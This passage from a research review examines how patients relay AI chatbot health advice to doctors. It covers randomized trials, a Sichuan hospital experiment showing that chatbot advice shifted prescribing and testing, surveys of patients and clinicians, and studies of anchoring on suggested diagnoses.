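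A simulation that makes the model look better than it is could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line relating simulated accuracy to human accuracy across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose by equal amounts, and a slope of 0 that they were unrelated. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. For choosing the next step, they were slightly higher, between 0.20 and 0.33. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a modest relationship but not a close one.

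### Newer models

The trial used models from 2024, which are now long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether real users would benefit. The research from 2026 partly answers that question.

Newer models do well on their own. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six of them, including GPT-5.3 Instant, gave an acceptable answer in 81.8% of cases when asked how urgently a patient needed care. The figure in the British trial was only 56.3%, though the cases were different and the newer study's scoring accepted a range of answers. Across four ways of presenting the same cases, overall accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 84.4%, but on four clear emergencies the share of responses that underestimated the urgency varied from 16.7% to 50.0%. Four cases are too few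 to estimate those rates reliably, but the errors shifted towards underestimating the urgency when the description was sparse and in natural language, which is how many patients write. No lay users took part, so the tests did not measure whether people make better use of the answers.

Lay users did gain from AI in a large randomised study of skin conditions. The study asked 2,345 Americans who had recently looked up a skin problem to assess photographs and short case histories. One group used ordinary web tools, another saw predictions from a prototype AI application, and a third used the same interface to see dermatologists' lists of possible conditions (ReachMD, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026). *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports that accuracy was 7.9% with web tools, 22.8%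 with the AI and 36.2% with the dermatologists' lists. The AI group was also more confident, but no better at understanding what to do next.

This differs from the British trial, where chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than people who mostly searched the web. The task probably explains much of the difference. Participants received the AI's predictions without having to describe the case, so they could not leave out a symptom. Skin conditions are also hard to look up in words, as the 7.9% suggests, so the AI had more room to help. The study comes from Google, which builds such tools. Google Research discusses the work in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*.

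The group that saw the dermatologists' lists is the most informative for the oversight chain. If those lists nearly always included the right condition, almost two-thirds of the participants' answers missed it even though experts had listed it. A better model would then not be enough to fix the loss between reply and user, because users would still lack the knowledge to choose from the list.

A larger chatbot trial in China is listed as complete, but its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives no results. Each of 6,360 adults assessed one of 48 short cases, consulted either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answered again. The researchers also tested four AI models and 33 experienced doctors on the same cases.

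### How close the trial comes to a real consultation

None of the British participants was ill. Someone with real gallstones can answer questions about the pain that a script doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* objects that studies like the British one make people commit to a single answer after one sitting, whereas patients live with their symptoms and can return to the question over time. Most of the scenarios also involved familiar illnesses, and Bean and colleagues accept that results might differ for rare ones.

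The larger limitation for the oversight chain is that a final answer only approximates what a patient would tell a doctor. The researchers asked participants which conditions were relevant to their decision, not what the chatbot had suggested. A participant who read "meningitis", thought it unlikely and left it off the list might still have mentioned it to a doctor. A patient can also show the doctor the whole conversation, in which case the relevant condition reaches the doctor in about 69% of cases instead of at most 34.5%. But the participants also had some advantages over patients, because they answered soon after the conversation and did not have to face a doctor who might disapprove. A patient may have to remember the reply for two weeks and then decide whether to mention it.

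### Searching the web before chatbots

The control group's better result raises the question of how much an ordinary web search helps. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave each of 5,000 US adults a description of under 50 words of a health problem and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. Participants named the three most likely diagnoses, searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again. The share whose three guesses included the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Their judgement of how soon the relative needed care did not improve (74.5% correct before the search, 74.1% after).

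The small rise is the net result of changes in both directions, since 9.6% of participants went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 5.4% went the other way. The remaining 85% kept their original answer, so most participants would have taken a doctor the same idea they had before searching. They were also no more confident in it than before. The descriptions contained enough information for a diagnosis, since 21 doctors who read the same few lines, without using the internet, were correct 95.7% of the time.

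Even the four-point gain may overstate how much the internet helped. Nobody in the study answered twice without searching, so some participants may have improved just by thinking about the case for longer.

These results are compatible with the British trial. Levine and Mehrotra compared people's answers before and after searching, while Bean and colleagues compared chatbot users with other people and did not ask either group for a guess beforehand. Searching may help a little, and the chatbots of 2024 may have helped less than searching did, possibly because a web page about gallstones lists the typical symptoms, including any that the reader would not have thought to mention to a chatbot.

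### What patients keep from the doctor

A patient who has picked out the right suggestion may still not pass it on, often for fear of the doctor's reaction, as the Polish survey found. In the rare-disease survey, 78.3% of patients and family members had not discussed AI-generated information with a professional, even though such patients and families often know more about the condition than the doctors they see.

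That percentage overstates how much they withheld, because 52 of the 115 respondents had never used AI for the disease and so had little to discuss. If the 23 people who had discussed AI with a professional were all users, about 40 of the 63 users, or a little over 60%, had not. Among the 23, 14 described the professional as supportive and nine as sceptical. That reception is better than many patients seem to expect, but people with a sympathetic doctor are probably more willing to raise the subject.

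In the same survey, 37 respondents reported that AI had influenced their medical decisions to some degree, but only 23 had discussed its information with a professional. At least 14 people therefore made decisions influenced by AI claims that they had not discussed with a professional.

Many of the users checked what they read by asking the chatbot for its sources or asking a second chatbot the same question. The researchers point out that this checking may never involve a clinician. It can also miss errors that only a specialist would recognise. One parent noticed that a chatbot had mistaken one type of mutation for another when reading a genetic report, an error few patients could have spotted.

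Checking of any kind may be less common among ordinary users. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Health professionals were the most popular choice for verifying information found on the internet, but only 40 of 132 people preferred them.

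Some patients hold back to avoid bothering their doctors. A woman with breast cancer, interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, asked a chatbot whether her headaches and diarrhoea were normal side effects "instead of constantly disturbing my physician". Diarrhoea during chemotherapy is sometimes dangerous, and a patient may not know when it is, even if her doctors are glad of the time saved. Patients probably conceal more than these interviews show, because the interviewer was an oncologist who had treated some of the participants.

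### Answers that become questions

Patients often ask the doctor a question prompted by a chatbot's answer without sharing the answer. Several of the cancer patients said reading up beforehand helped them ask more focused questions in a short appointment. In the rare-disease survey, 17 people had used AI to prepare questions for a visit.

Asking "Could it be my gallbladder?" leaves out nearly everything the model wrote, but it may serve the patient well because it gives the doctor a lead to follow without asking them to accept or reject a chatbot's conclusion. In the antidepressant trial, too, doctors took a fuller history after a general question about medication than after a request for a brand. But the doctor may not know that the patient already has an answer and will compare the two. One cancer patient's trust in AI grew because "it was usually saying what my physician said", so her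 doctor was helping to build her confidence in the chatbot, perhaps without knowing it.

The chatbot's influence can continue over many visits. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues asked 25 patients to keep a diary of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to help them communicate with clinicians, negotiate decisions about their care and understand medical jargon. A chatbot may therefore shape a patient's account of the illness before the doctor hears it and explain the doctor's reply afterwards. Some developers want to build products that do this, and Google has tested an agent that prepares patients for a visit. The study covers only 25 people, so it cannot show how common these uses are. The researchers also told participants at the start that the tools were no replacement for medical care, which may have made them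 more careful than other users.

### Caveats and sources lost in retelling

When patients repeat a chatbot's claim, they probably drop much of the hedging around it. None of the studies above measured this, because none recorded both what the chatbot wrote and what the patient then told the doctor. The British trial offers indirect evidence, since participants cut the number of suggestions from an average of 2.21 to 1.33, and the alternatives they dropped also showed how uncertain the model was. A doctor who hears only one of several possibilities may not realize that the chatbot left the question open.

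A patient may repeat a chatbot's claim to a doctor without saying where it came from, as some of the cancer patients did. The doctor may then assume that the claim is an earlier doctor's opinion or the patient's own hunch, and would weigh either of those differently from a chatbot's suggestion.

Experiments on rumours and risk suggest how retelling changes a message. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave people information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent and had them pass it along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the way, and people altered them to fit what they already believed. A patient who retells a chatbot's answer is usually the only link between the chatbot and the doctor, so the answer should be distorted less than a message that has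 passed through ten people.

A patient's preconceptions can still do harm in a single step, especially since the patient also wrote the question. Someone who suspects stress may ask the chatbot whether stress could be the cause, remember the part of the reply that agreed, and tell the doctor that the AI thinks it is stress. The doctor then hears the patient's own guess presented as an independent opinion.

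## What happens to treatment and trust when patients consult a chatbot first?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested whether a chatbot's advice to real patients changes what their doctors do, which the British trial could not show because it ended with the participants' final answers. In a preregistered experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, they offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments, then compared those patients' medical records with the records of patients who were not offered it.

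Patients in China book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to explain things beforehand, and a visit at this hospital lasts about nine minutes. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers. The researchers expected few of these mostly rural patients to be using AI already, so the comparison group would include few AI users.

### Two rounds of random assignment

The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers randomly split the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors into a group of 117, some of whose patients would receive a link to the chatbot, and a group of 62, none of whose patients would. Each time a patient booked online with one of the 117, a second random draw decided whether that patient got the link. The resulting sample had 5,828 completed visits with the link, 5,838 visits to the same doctors without it, and 6,010 visits to the other doctors.

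The antibiotic trial compared patients of the same doctor to measure the effect of offering a chatbot, but this comparison would mislead if the doctors themselves changed how they prescribed. If a doctor heard several patients repeat the chatbot's warnings about antibiotics and began prescribing fewer to everyone, patients without the link would also get fewer, and the chatbot's effect would look smaller than it was. Researchers can check for this using the 62 doctors whose patients never received a link. None of the doctors knew about the experiment.

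The chatbot ran on a widely used general-purpose model that a startup had adapted for healthcare. Patients received a link to the chatbot as soon as they booked, about 25 hours before the appointment on average. They used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to try it.

Low take-up shrinks any difference between the groups. If the chatbot changed the outcome of a quarter of its users' visits and had no effect on anyone else, the groups' outcomes would differ by only about four percentage points (0.17 × 25).

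### What the chatbot told patients

The researchers could read the conversations from 956 visits, which contained 1,192 patient messages and replies. In two-thirds of the messages, patients described symptoms and wanted to know the cause. The researchers searched the text for mentions of tests and medicines, then had GPT-4o classify whether each reply recommended the test or medicine and whether it included a caution.

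| Topic | Share of patient messages raising it | Share of chatbot replies raising it | Recommended without caution | Included a caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| General medication | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

The last two columns give shares of the replies that mentioned the topic. In those replies, the chatbot nearly always encouraged tests and usually added warnings about medicines. It raised both subjects far more often than patients did.

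Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to developers' worries about liability. Someone harmed by a drug that a chatbot recommended might sue the developer, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary blood test. OpenAI, for example, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its published model guidelines, and instructed its models to give medical information but not definitive advice.

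Other models showed the same slant. The researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. They all recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, and the researchers argue that a neutral summary of the medical evidence would not vary so much between developers. This variation is a good reason to think design choices affect how models discuss medicines, though it doesn't show that liability is the motive. The argument doesn't apply to tests, on which the models barely differed.

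The coding rules probably exaggerate the contrast. A reply that listed tests and explained their purpose counted as recommending them, and a reply that told patients not to take antibiotics on their own counted as cautioning against antibiotics. A careful doctor who had not yet examined the patient might well write both. The researchers compared the chatbot with other models but not with doctors, so the figures show that it tended to recommend tests and caution against medicines, but not how far this departs from good advice.

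### What the doctors then did

The doctors' decisions shifted in the same two directions as the advice.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Change from offering the chatbot | Estimated change from using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 points | −12.9 points |
| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 points | −8.9 points |
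| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16.1 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

The estimated effects of the offer on overall prescribing and testing are fairly precise, with margins of error of about 1.2 and 1.6 points. The drop in return visits is only marginally significant, and is not even that when the researchers account for similarities between visits to the same doctor. The fall in antibiotics is also less certain, because it was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers kept only each patient's first visit during the experiment. In that analysis, overall prescribing still fell by 3.7 points and testing still rose by 3.6.

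The last column divides the effect of the offer by the share of patients who took it up. For prescriptions, 4.6 divided by 0.17 is about 27. This assumes that the link made no difference to patients who ignored it, which is mostly plausible. But the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the tool, and some may have asked another chatbot instead. Any effect on those patients would inflate the estimate for users. The estimate also applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot when offered it, and an older farmer who ignored the link might have reacted differently.

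Even with those reservations, the effect is large. It implies that about a quarter of users left without a prescription they would otherwise have received. Requests from actors playing patients had effects of a similar size in the antidepressant trial, although those actors were asking for medicine.

Savings on medicines roughly cancelled out the extra spending on tests. The total cost of a visit, which averaged 206 yuan, changed by an estimated half a yuan or so, with a margin of error of about 14 yuan either way.

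### A lean that gets past the doctor

Qualified doctors decided on every one of these prescriptions and tests, yet overall their decisions shifted towards what the chatbot had been telling patients. It is hard to see how an individual doctor could have noticed, since it is not unusual for a patient to be wary of antibiotics and want a blood test, and agreeing is often reasonable. The shift becomes visible only when someone adds up thousands of visits. Similarly, an expert who checks relayed claims one at a time may be good at catching false ones but still be unable to tell that the claims all lean the same way.

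The effect depended partly on the doctor's attitude. After the experiment, the researchers asked doctors how helpful they found the medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere. Among doctors who answered "very helpful", offering patients the chatbot reduced prescribing by about 10.4 points and increased testing by 9.4. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing rose by 0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero.

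So the extra tests came mostly through doctors who welcomed patients' input. Chen and colleagues say the same of the fall in prescribing, but their estimates support this less well. The averages imply that the most welcoming doctors handled only about a fifth of the visits. If so, more than half of the total fall in prescribing happened with other doctors. Prescribing to patients with the link also fell among doctors who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations, by about 3.2 points, compared with 6.8 among the rest.

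One possible reason for the difference between tests and medicines is that a patient can refuse a prescription whatever the doctor thinks, but cannot order a scan. A doctor who dislikes outside advice can therefore block a request for a test more easily than a refusal of a drug. The evidence on doctors' attitudes is limited because they answered after the experiment, when a month of pleasant or unpleasant visits could have influenced what they said.

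The researchers randomised access to a chatbot, but not the direction of its advice. Patients who used it may also have described their symptoms better, which alone might lead doctors to prescribe less. The changes in care closely matched the advice, so its slant is a likely cause, but a firm test would require giving patients chatbots that lean in different directions. Doctors may also have ordered tests to protect themselves from patients who seemed likely to dispute their judgement. The researchers cannot rule this out, but they consider it less likely because the increase in testing was concentrated among the doctors who were most receptive to patients.

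The doctors may have been right to go along with their patients. Overprescribing is common in China, and prescriptions for traditional medicine and antibiotics fell mostly among doctors who had prescribed more of them than their department's median before the experiment. Among those doctors, prescriptions for traditional medicine fell by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 among the others. The chatbot may have reduced overprescribing, as the actors who knew about antibiotics did in the experiment by Currie and colleagues, although heavy prescribers also had more to cut.

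If this reading is correct, the doctors were doing what an expert checker should do when a relayed claim is sound. We still wouldn't know how they would respond to a model whose advice was biased in a harmful direction. The brand requests in the antidepressant trial suggest that they might partly follow that advice.

### Why other patients saw no change

Patients without the link had much the same outcomes whether or not their doctor also saw chatbot users. The doctors' habits didn't change afterwards either. In the weekly records, a gap between the two groups of doctors opened in the second week of the experiment and closed when it ended.

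This null result is partly reassuring because the chatbot's lean did not spread through the doctors to patients who had never consulted it. It also suggests that the doctors learned nothing general from the patients who had consulted it. If they had noticed a pattern in what these patients wanted, they might have adjusted their practice, either because they found the chatbot's advice convincing or to compensate for it.

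But the doctors had little opportunity to notice. Chatbot users made up about 9% of the experiment's visits to the 117 doctors, who also saw patients who had not booked online. A month with so few chatbot users is weak evidence of what would happen in a clinic where half the patients have asked an AI first.

The patients themselves may have changed a little. The researchers followed them from October to December 2025, when the links no longer worked. Patients who had received the link in the summer were as likely as others to get a prescription, but their visits were 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. This marginal result could mean that one conversation had a lasting effect on what patients asked for, or that some of them had started using other chatbots.

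### Were the patients better off?

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether fewer prescriptions and more tests were good for patients, and nobody reviewed the individual cases to find out. Fewer prescriptions would be good if the missing ones were unnecessary, and the additional tests may have found illnesses that doctors would otherwise have missed. But some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed, and some tests may have cost money and found nothing.

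The prescribing figures are a further reason for caution. The share of visits with any prescription fell by 4.6 points, while the share with traditional medicine fell by 2.2 and the share with antibiotics by 1.5. Even if each of those lost prescriptions had been the only one at its visit, they would leave about a point of the decline unexplained. Some patients must therefore have gone without other medicines, and the case that Chinese doctors overprescribe those is less specific.

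The lower rate of return visits is ambiguous, because patients may have got better, felt confident enough to manage at home, or gone somewhere else. As evidence about the oversight chain, the best available experiment therefore shows that relayed AI advice changed experts' decisions, but not whether it made those decisions more or less accurate.

### What patients and doctors thought of the visits

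The researchers also surveyed patients within about a day of the visit. Of those who had received the link, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of other patients. After adjustment for patients' characteristics and which doctor they saw, the gap was 4.1 points and statistically significant. Patients with the link were also 3.5 points less likely to say communication had gone very smoothly, a marginally significant difference. They were 3.2 points less likely to be very satisfied, but that difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for the paper's headline finding that access reduced satisfaction.

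Only 13% of patients answered this survey, and the rate was lower among those with the link (11%) than among other patients of the same doctors (13.5%), so the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Patients' stated intentions also did not match the hospital's records, which showed that patients with the link bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests as often as everyone else. Perhaps those who objected to a drug had already told the doctor during the consultation and left without a prescription, so they had none to leave unfilled.

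Doctors' impressions were more favourable. Doctors whose patients could receive the link were more likely than the other doctors to say that their patients described symptoms very clearly (24.8% against 19.4%), that patients understood their condition well (22.9% against 19.4%) and that communication was very smooth (36.7% against 30.6%). But they were 5.7 percentage points less likely to call their patients very compliant.

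These differences are weak evidence. Nearly all the doctors replied, but there were only 171, and a gap of five or six percentage points amounts to three or four of the 62 doctors in the comparison group. In the adjusted analysis, only the differences in clarity and compliance were even marginally significant. The doctors were also rating all their patients, most of whom had never opened the hospital's chatbot.

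If patients did describe their symptoms more clearly, their descriptions may have come partly from the AI. In the four-week diary study by Cao and colleagues, one patient reported learning from an AI that the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection include discharge and muffled hearing. A patient who repeats those words to a doctor is easier to understand, but may describe a more typical case than they really have.

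### Trust when the chatbot and the doctor agree

Another study had more positive results on trust. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and then surveyed 546 others. Most interviewees said AI had strengthened their trust in doctors, or at least not weakened it. Some had more confidence in a diagnosis because the chatbot had suggested the same thing. Others used the chatbot after a short appointment to understand why the doctor had chosen a treatment, and became less suspicious that the treatment was unnecessary.

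The survey results fit this account. On five-point scales, each extra point of perceived agreement between the AI and the doctor was associated with 0.15 points more trust in doctors, and each extra point of help in understanding the doctor's reasoning with 0.20 points more. But everyone in the survey used AI, so they can't be compared with patients who don't. The AI conversation and the doctor's visit could also be about different illnesses. Someone with a favorable view of both doctors and technology would give high ratings throughout, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences between respondents.

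These findings are compatible with the lower intended compliance in Sichuan if trust depends on whether the chatbot and the doctor agree. The hospital's chatbot tended to advise caution about medicines, while almost nine in ten visits ended with a prescription, so disagreement was probably common.

Ding and Wang describe a serious disagreement that began when a chatbot told a patient that her radiating pain could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination as well. The examination found nothing wrong, and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The patient then trusted the first doctor less, though ruling out another cause may have been sensible given the information available at the time.

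In another case, a relayed claim changed the treatment. A patient with gum disease had a toothache in the night and learned from a chatbot that irrigation (rinsing out the inflamed area) might relieve it. The dentist recommended extraction the next day. The patient, afraid of losing the tooth, asked whether irrigation was worth trying first, and the dentist agreed. The suggestion was useful because it let the patient raise a preference the dentist did not know about, and the dentist could judge at once whether irrigation was feasible.

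Many of these patients hid that their questions came from an AI, as patients did in the Polish survey. But in Sichuan, 80.6% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor. People who answer surveys may be more open than most, and the chatbot was probably easier to mention because the hospital had recommended it. The hospital's system logged every conversation in full, and the researchers linked these logs to the medical records for their analysis. The doctors, however, were unaware of the experiment and depended on patients to tell them what the chatbot had said.

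### When the two disagree in psychiatry

Consulting a chatbot can bring patients into conflict with their psychiatrists. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) analysed written comments from 311 South Korean psychiatrists and trainees, 218 of whom described experiences with AI in practice. Some reported that patients had checked their advice against a chatbot's or requested a medicine it had recommended.

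One psychiatrist met a patient who was angry that ChatGPT's diagnosis differed from that of the doctor in charge of their care, and who no longer trusted that doctor. According to the psychiatrist, the doctor was right, and the chatbot was wrong because the patient had entered only the symptoms they acknowledged having. This is the loss at the first step of the oversight chain, but here the wrong answer also turned the patient against an expert who had the full picture, an effect the British trial could not measure.

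Agreement can mislead for the same reason. A patient who gives the doctor and the chatbot the same partial story may get the same wrong answer from both and take the second as confirmation of the first.

Other psychiatrists had better experiences. One described a patient who regularly discussed their concerns with an AI, brought a summary to the clinic and asked for the doctor's opinion. The psychiatrist thought this made good use of the short appointment, and noted that the patient was highly intelligent and had raised clinically important subjects. Kim and colleagues had asked for memorable events, so the comments are examples of what can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

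### How doctors say they respond

Patients and clinicians give somewhat different accounts of how clinicians respond when a patient brings in an AI's answer. *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software. In it, 59% of patients said the clinician had welcomed the information and engaged with it, 20% said the clinician had listened without fully engaging, and 19% said the clinician had acknowledged the information but not discussed it. Among doctors and nurses, 87% said they reviewed such information and then either explained how it compared with the evidence or worked it into the discussion. Clinicians may overstate how much they engage, or patients may not realise that a doctor who says little has considered the information.

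Wolters Kluwer also reports that 42% of patients frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments. This is hard to believe of patients in general, since only 32% of US adults told KFF they had used AI for any health advice in the past year. Wolters Kluwer's respondents were probably much more enthusiastic about AI than most patients.

Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 doctors in Saudi Arabia in January and February 2026. Two-thirds had met a patient in the previous six months who used AI to look up health information. Of these 262 doctors, 75.6% said they discussed the information when patients presented it, and 55.3% said they took it into account. About two-thirds found that it made clinical decisions harder.

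Doctors were more divided on how AI affects their relationship with patients. Overall, 40.5% thought its influence was positive, 29.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Younger doctors viewed patients' AI use much more favourably than older ones. On a combined score that ran from 5 to 22 in this sample, doctors under 30 averaged 17.8 and those aged 50 or over averaged 10.2. The researchers recruited through social media and asked doctors to pass the questionnaire on, so the exact percentages may not hold for Saudi doctors generally, but recruitment alone is unlikely to explain such a large age gap.

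### Minutes and messages

No published study seems to have timed consultations to see whether they take longer when patients bring in a chatbot's claims. In the Saudi survey, 79.4% of the doctors who had met such patients agreed that they spent more time with them. This figure is not comparable with the share of American doctors, about half as large, who told Murray and colleagues that internet information had made a visit less efficient. The Saudi doctors were responding to a general statement rather than describing a single visit, and people tend to agree with survey statements. A longer visit is also not necessarily a less efficient one. Chen and colleagues report the nine-minute average at their hospital but do not compare the length of visits with and without the link.

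A randomised trial in China did time consultations, but it tested a chatbot that took the patient's history and worked on a preliminary diagnosis and test orders before the patient saw a specialist (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of more than a quarter. The chatbot saved time by doing part of the specialist's job in advance, whereas a patient who arrives with an answer from ChatGPT may add to the doctor's work, because someone has to check that answer.

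*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes two further planned trials that will record how long consultations last when patients have received AI-written plain-language versions of their medical documents. The researchers expect little change, or perhaps shorter visits if doctors have less to explain. These trials also won't address the problem of relayed claims, since the patients will receive a simplified document, not a chatbot's opinion.

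There are good data on how many messages patients send to their doctors, but not on how many of them involve AI. In a study of records from more than 2,000 US hospitals, reported in the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), messages through online patient portals rose from 0.99 per active patient in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, while office visits rose by only 17%. Chatbots may have contributed by making messages easier to write or by giving patients more to ask about. But the period starts almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and the study did not separately count messages that a chatbot wrote or prompted.

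In Britain, the evidence on written workload is anecdotal. Pulse's *Patients using AI to send legal letters to GP practices* quotes an adviser at Medical Protection, which provides doctors with legal cover. The adviser described a growing number of letters, up to 25 pages long, that patients had written with AI. Some threatened legal action based on arguments that may not exist in law. The practice has to read all of such a letter to find out whether it contains a genuine complaint, even though a patient can produce one in seconds.

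## Can the expert catch the errors that patients bring?

The hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues left open whether patients' use of a chatbot makes doctors' decisions more accurate. A direct test would send doctors patients who bring a right or a wrong diagnosis from an AI, then compare the doctors' conclusions with the known answer. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although one is on a public register of trials. Burtch (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, describes a plan to assign between 288 and 960 doctors at random to three groups. Each doctor will have an online consultation with an AI-simulated patient, whose opening message will contain no suggested diagnosis, one from an AI or one from a friend of a friend. The third group can help separate the effect of hearing any suggestion from the effect of hearing that an AI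 made it.

The trial was due to end in February 2026, but the register contains no results or information on whether the suggested diagnoses were correct. For now, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which doctors received a suggestion from a list, a colleague's letter or an AI system.

### Before or after the doctor has a view

Two tendencies could keep a doctor from noticing that a claim is wrong. Anchoring is the pull of an early suggestion on a later judgement, whoever makes the suggestion. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias as a problem of how people allocate attention. A doctor who hears "ChatGPT thinks it's my gallbladder" could be subject to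 both tendencies, but only to anchoring if the patient doesn't mention ChatGPT.

The timing of a patient's suggestion matters because doctors usually think of one or a few diagnoses within seconds of hearing about a problem. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) explains that these first ideas guide which questions doctors ask and how they interpret the answers. A suggestion that arrives before the doctor has a view can become one of those first ideas. If a patient suggests gallstones, for example, the doctor may ask whether the pain follows fatty meals but not whether it spreads to the arm, which could point to a heart attack.

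If the suggestion comes later, the doctor already has a view to compare it with. The greater risk is then that the doctor will dismiss a correct suggestion, because doctors who feel sure of a first diagnosis look for less information and change their minds less often. Patients usually speak first in a consultation, so their claims tend to come early, but a patient who checks the doctor's advice with a chatbot afterwards brings the claim late.

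Short appointments may increase the influence of an AI's claims on the expert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which time pressure increased the influence of an AI's advice on pathologists' final judgements. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, though this may also lead them to ignore good advice.

### Suggestions from a list

Kourtidis and colleagues ran three online experiments with family doctors in England. The doctors read a short description of a patient and wrote down a diagnosis. In some cases they then saw a list of other possible diagnoses before they received more information. The researchers expected the list to make doctors less certain and more willing to change their minds. In the first experiment, with 194 doctors, the list made little difference. Doctors changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with a list and 46.9% without one.

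In the second experiment, 248 doctors could ask for further details about the patient. The researchers had designed these details to favour no particular diagnosis. Doctors who had seen a list rated the details as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis than doctors who had not, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The list usually included the doctor's own diagnosis, so it may have reassured doctors instead of making them doubt.

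To test this, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and showed the shorter list to a new group of doctors. Among doctors in both experiments who had started with the most likely diagnosis, 9.4% changed it when the list included it, compared with 18.9% when the list left it out and 18.0% when there was no list. A list of alternatives did not measurably increase how often doctors changed their diagnosis, and seeing their own diagnosis on the list seems to have made them less likely to reconsider.

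This was not necessarily harmful. The extra details gave doctors no good reason to abandon the likeliest diagnosis, and the researchers measured changes of mind, not accuracy. The doctors who saw the shorter list were also a separate sample, so chance differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. But the result suggests a risk that doctors will stop looking for other diagnoses sooner when a patient's chatbot agrees with their first impression, even if the chatbot had no more information than they had.

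Lists can also help. In three earlier trials from the same research group, family doctors received a list of possible diagnoses at the start of each case, based on the patient's main symptom, age and risk factors. Their accuracy improved in all three, including one in which actors played the patients, and neither consultation time nor the number of tests rose significantly. A list may work better in a realistic consultation because the doctor can ask about each possibility.

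Patients who retell a chatbot's answer may lose this benefit if they tell the doctor only one of its suggestions. Participants in the British trial dropped some of the suggestions they received.

### A diagnosis in a referral letter

In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to a single suggested diagnosis. They gave Dutch medical interns six invented GP referral letters. For each intern, two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one and two gave only the main complaint. The researchers told the interns that they were piloting cases for teaching, and analysed the answers of 39 who completed the task.

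Wrong suggestions did not measurably reduce the interns' accuracy. Interns gave fully correct answers in 56% of cases with a wrong suggestion, 59% with a correct one and 47% with none, and these differences could easily be chance. But they listed fewer possible diagnoses after a suggestion, with an average of 1.52 after a correct one and 1.42 after a wrong one, compared with 1.85 without one. That could matter if the patient does not improve and the doctor has no other diagnosis in mind.

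The accuracy result is weak evidence that the interns caught the errors. In the case of a twisted ovary, only two of 12 interns were right without a suggestion, so a wrong suggestion could hardly lower their accuracy. Two of 15 were right when the letter suggested appendicitis, and six of 12 were right when it correctly suggested a twisted ovary. Each intern also saw only two letters of each kind, so the study could have missed a modest harm.

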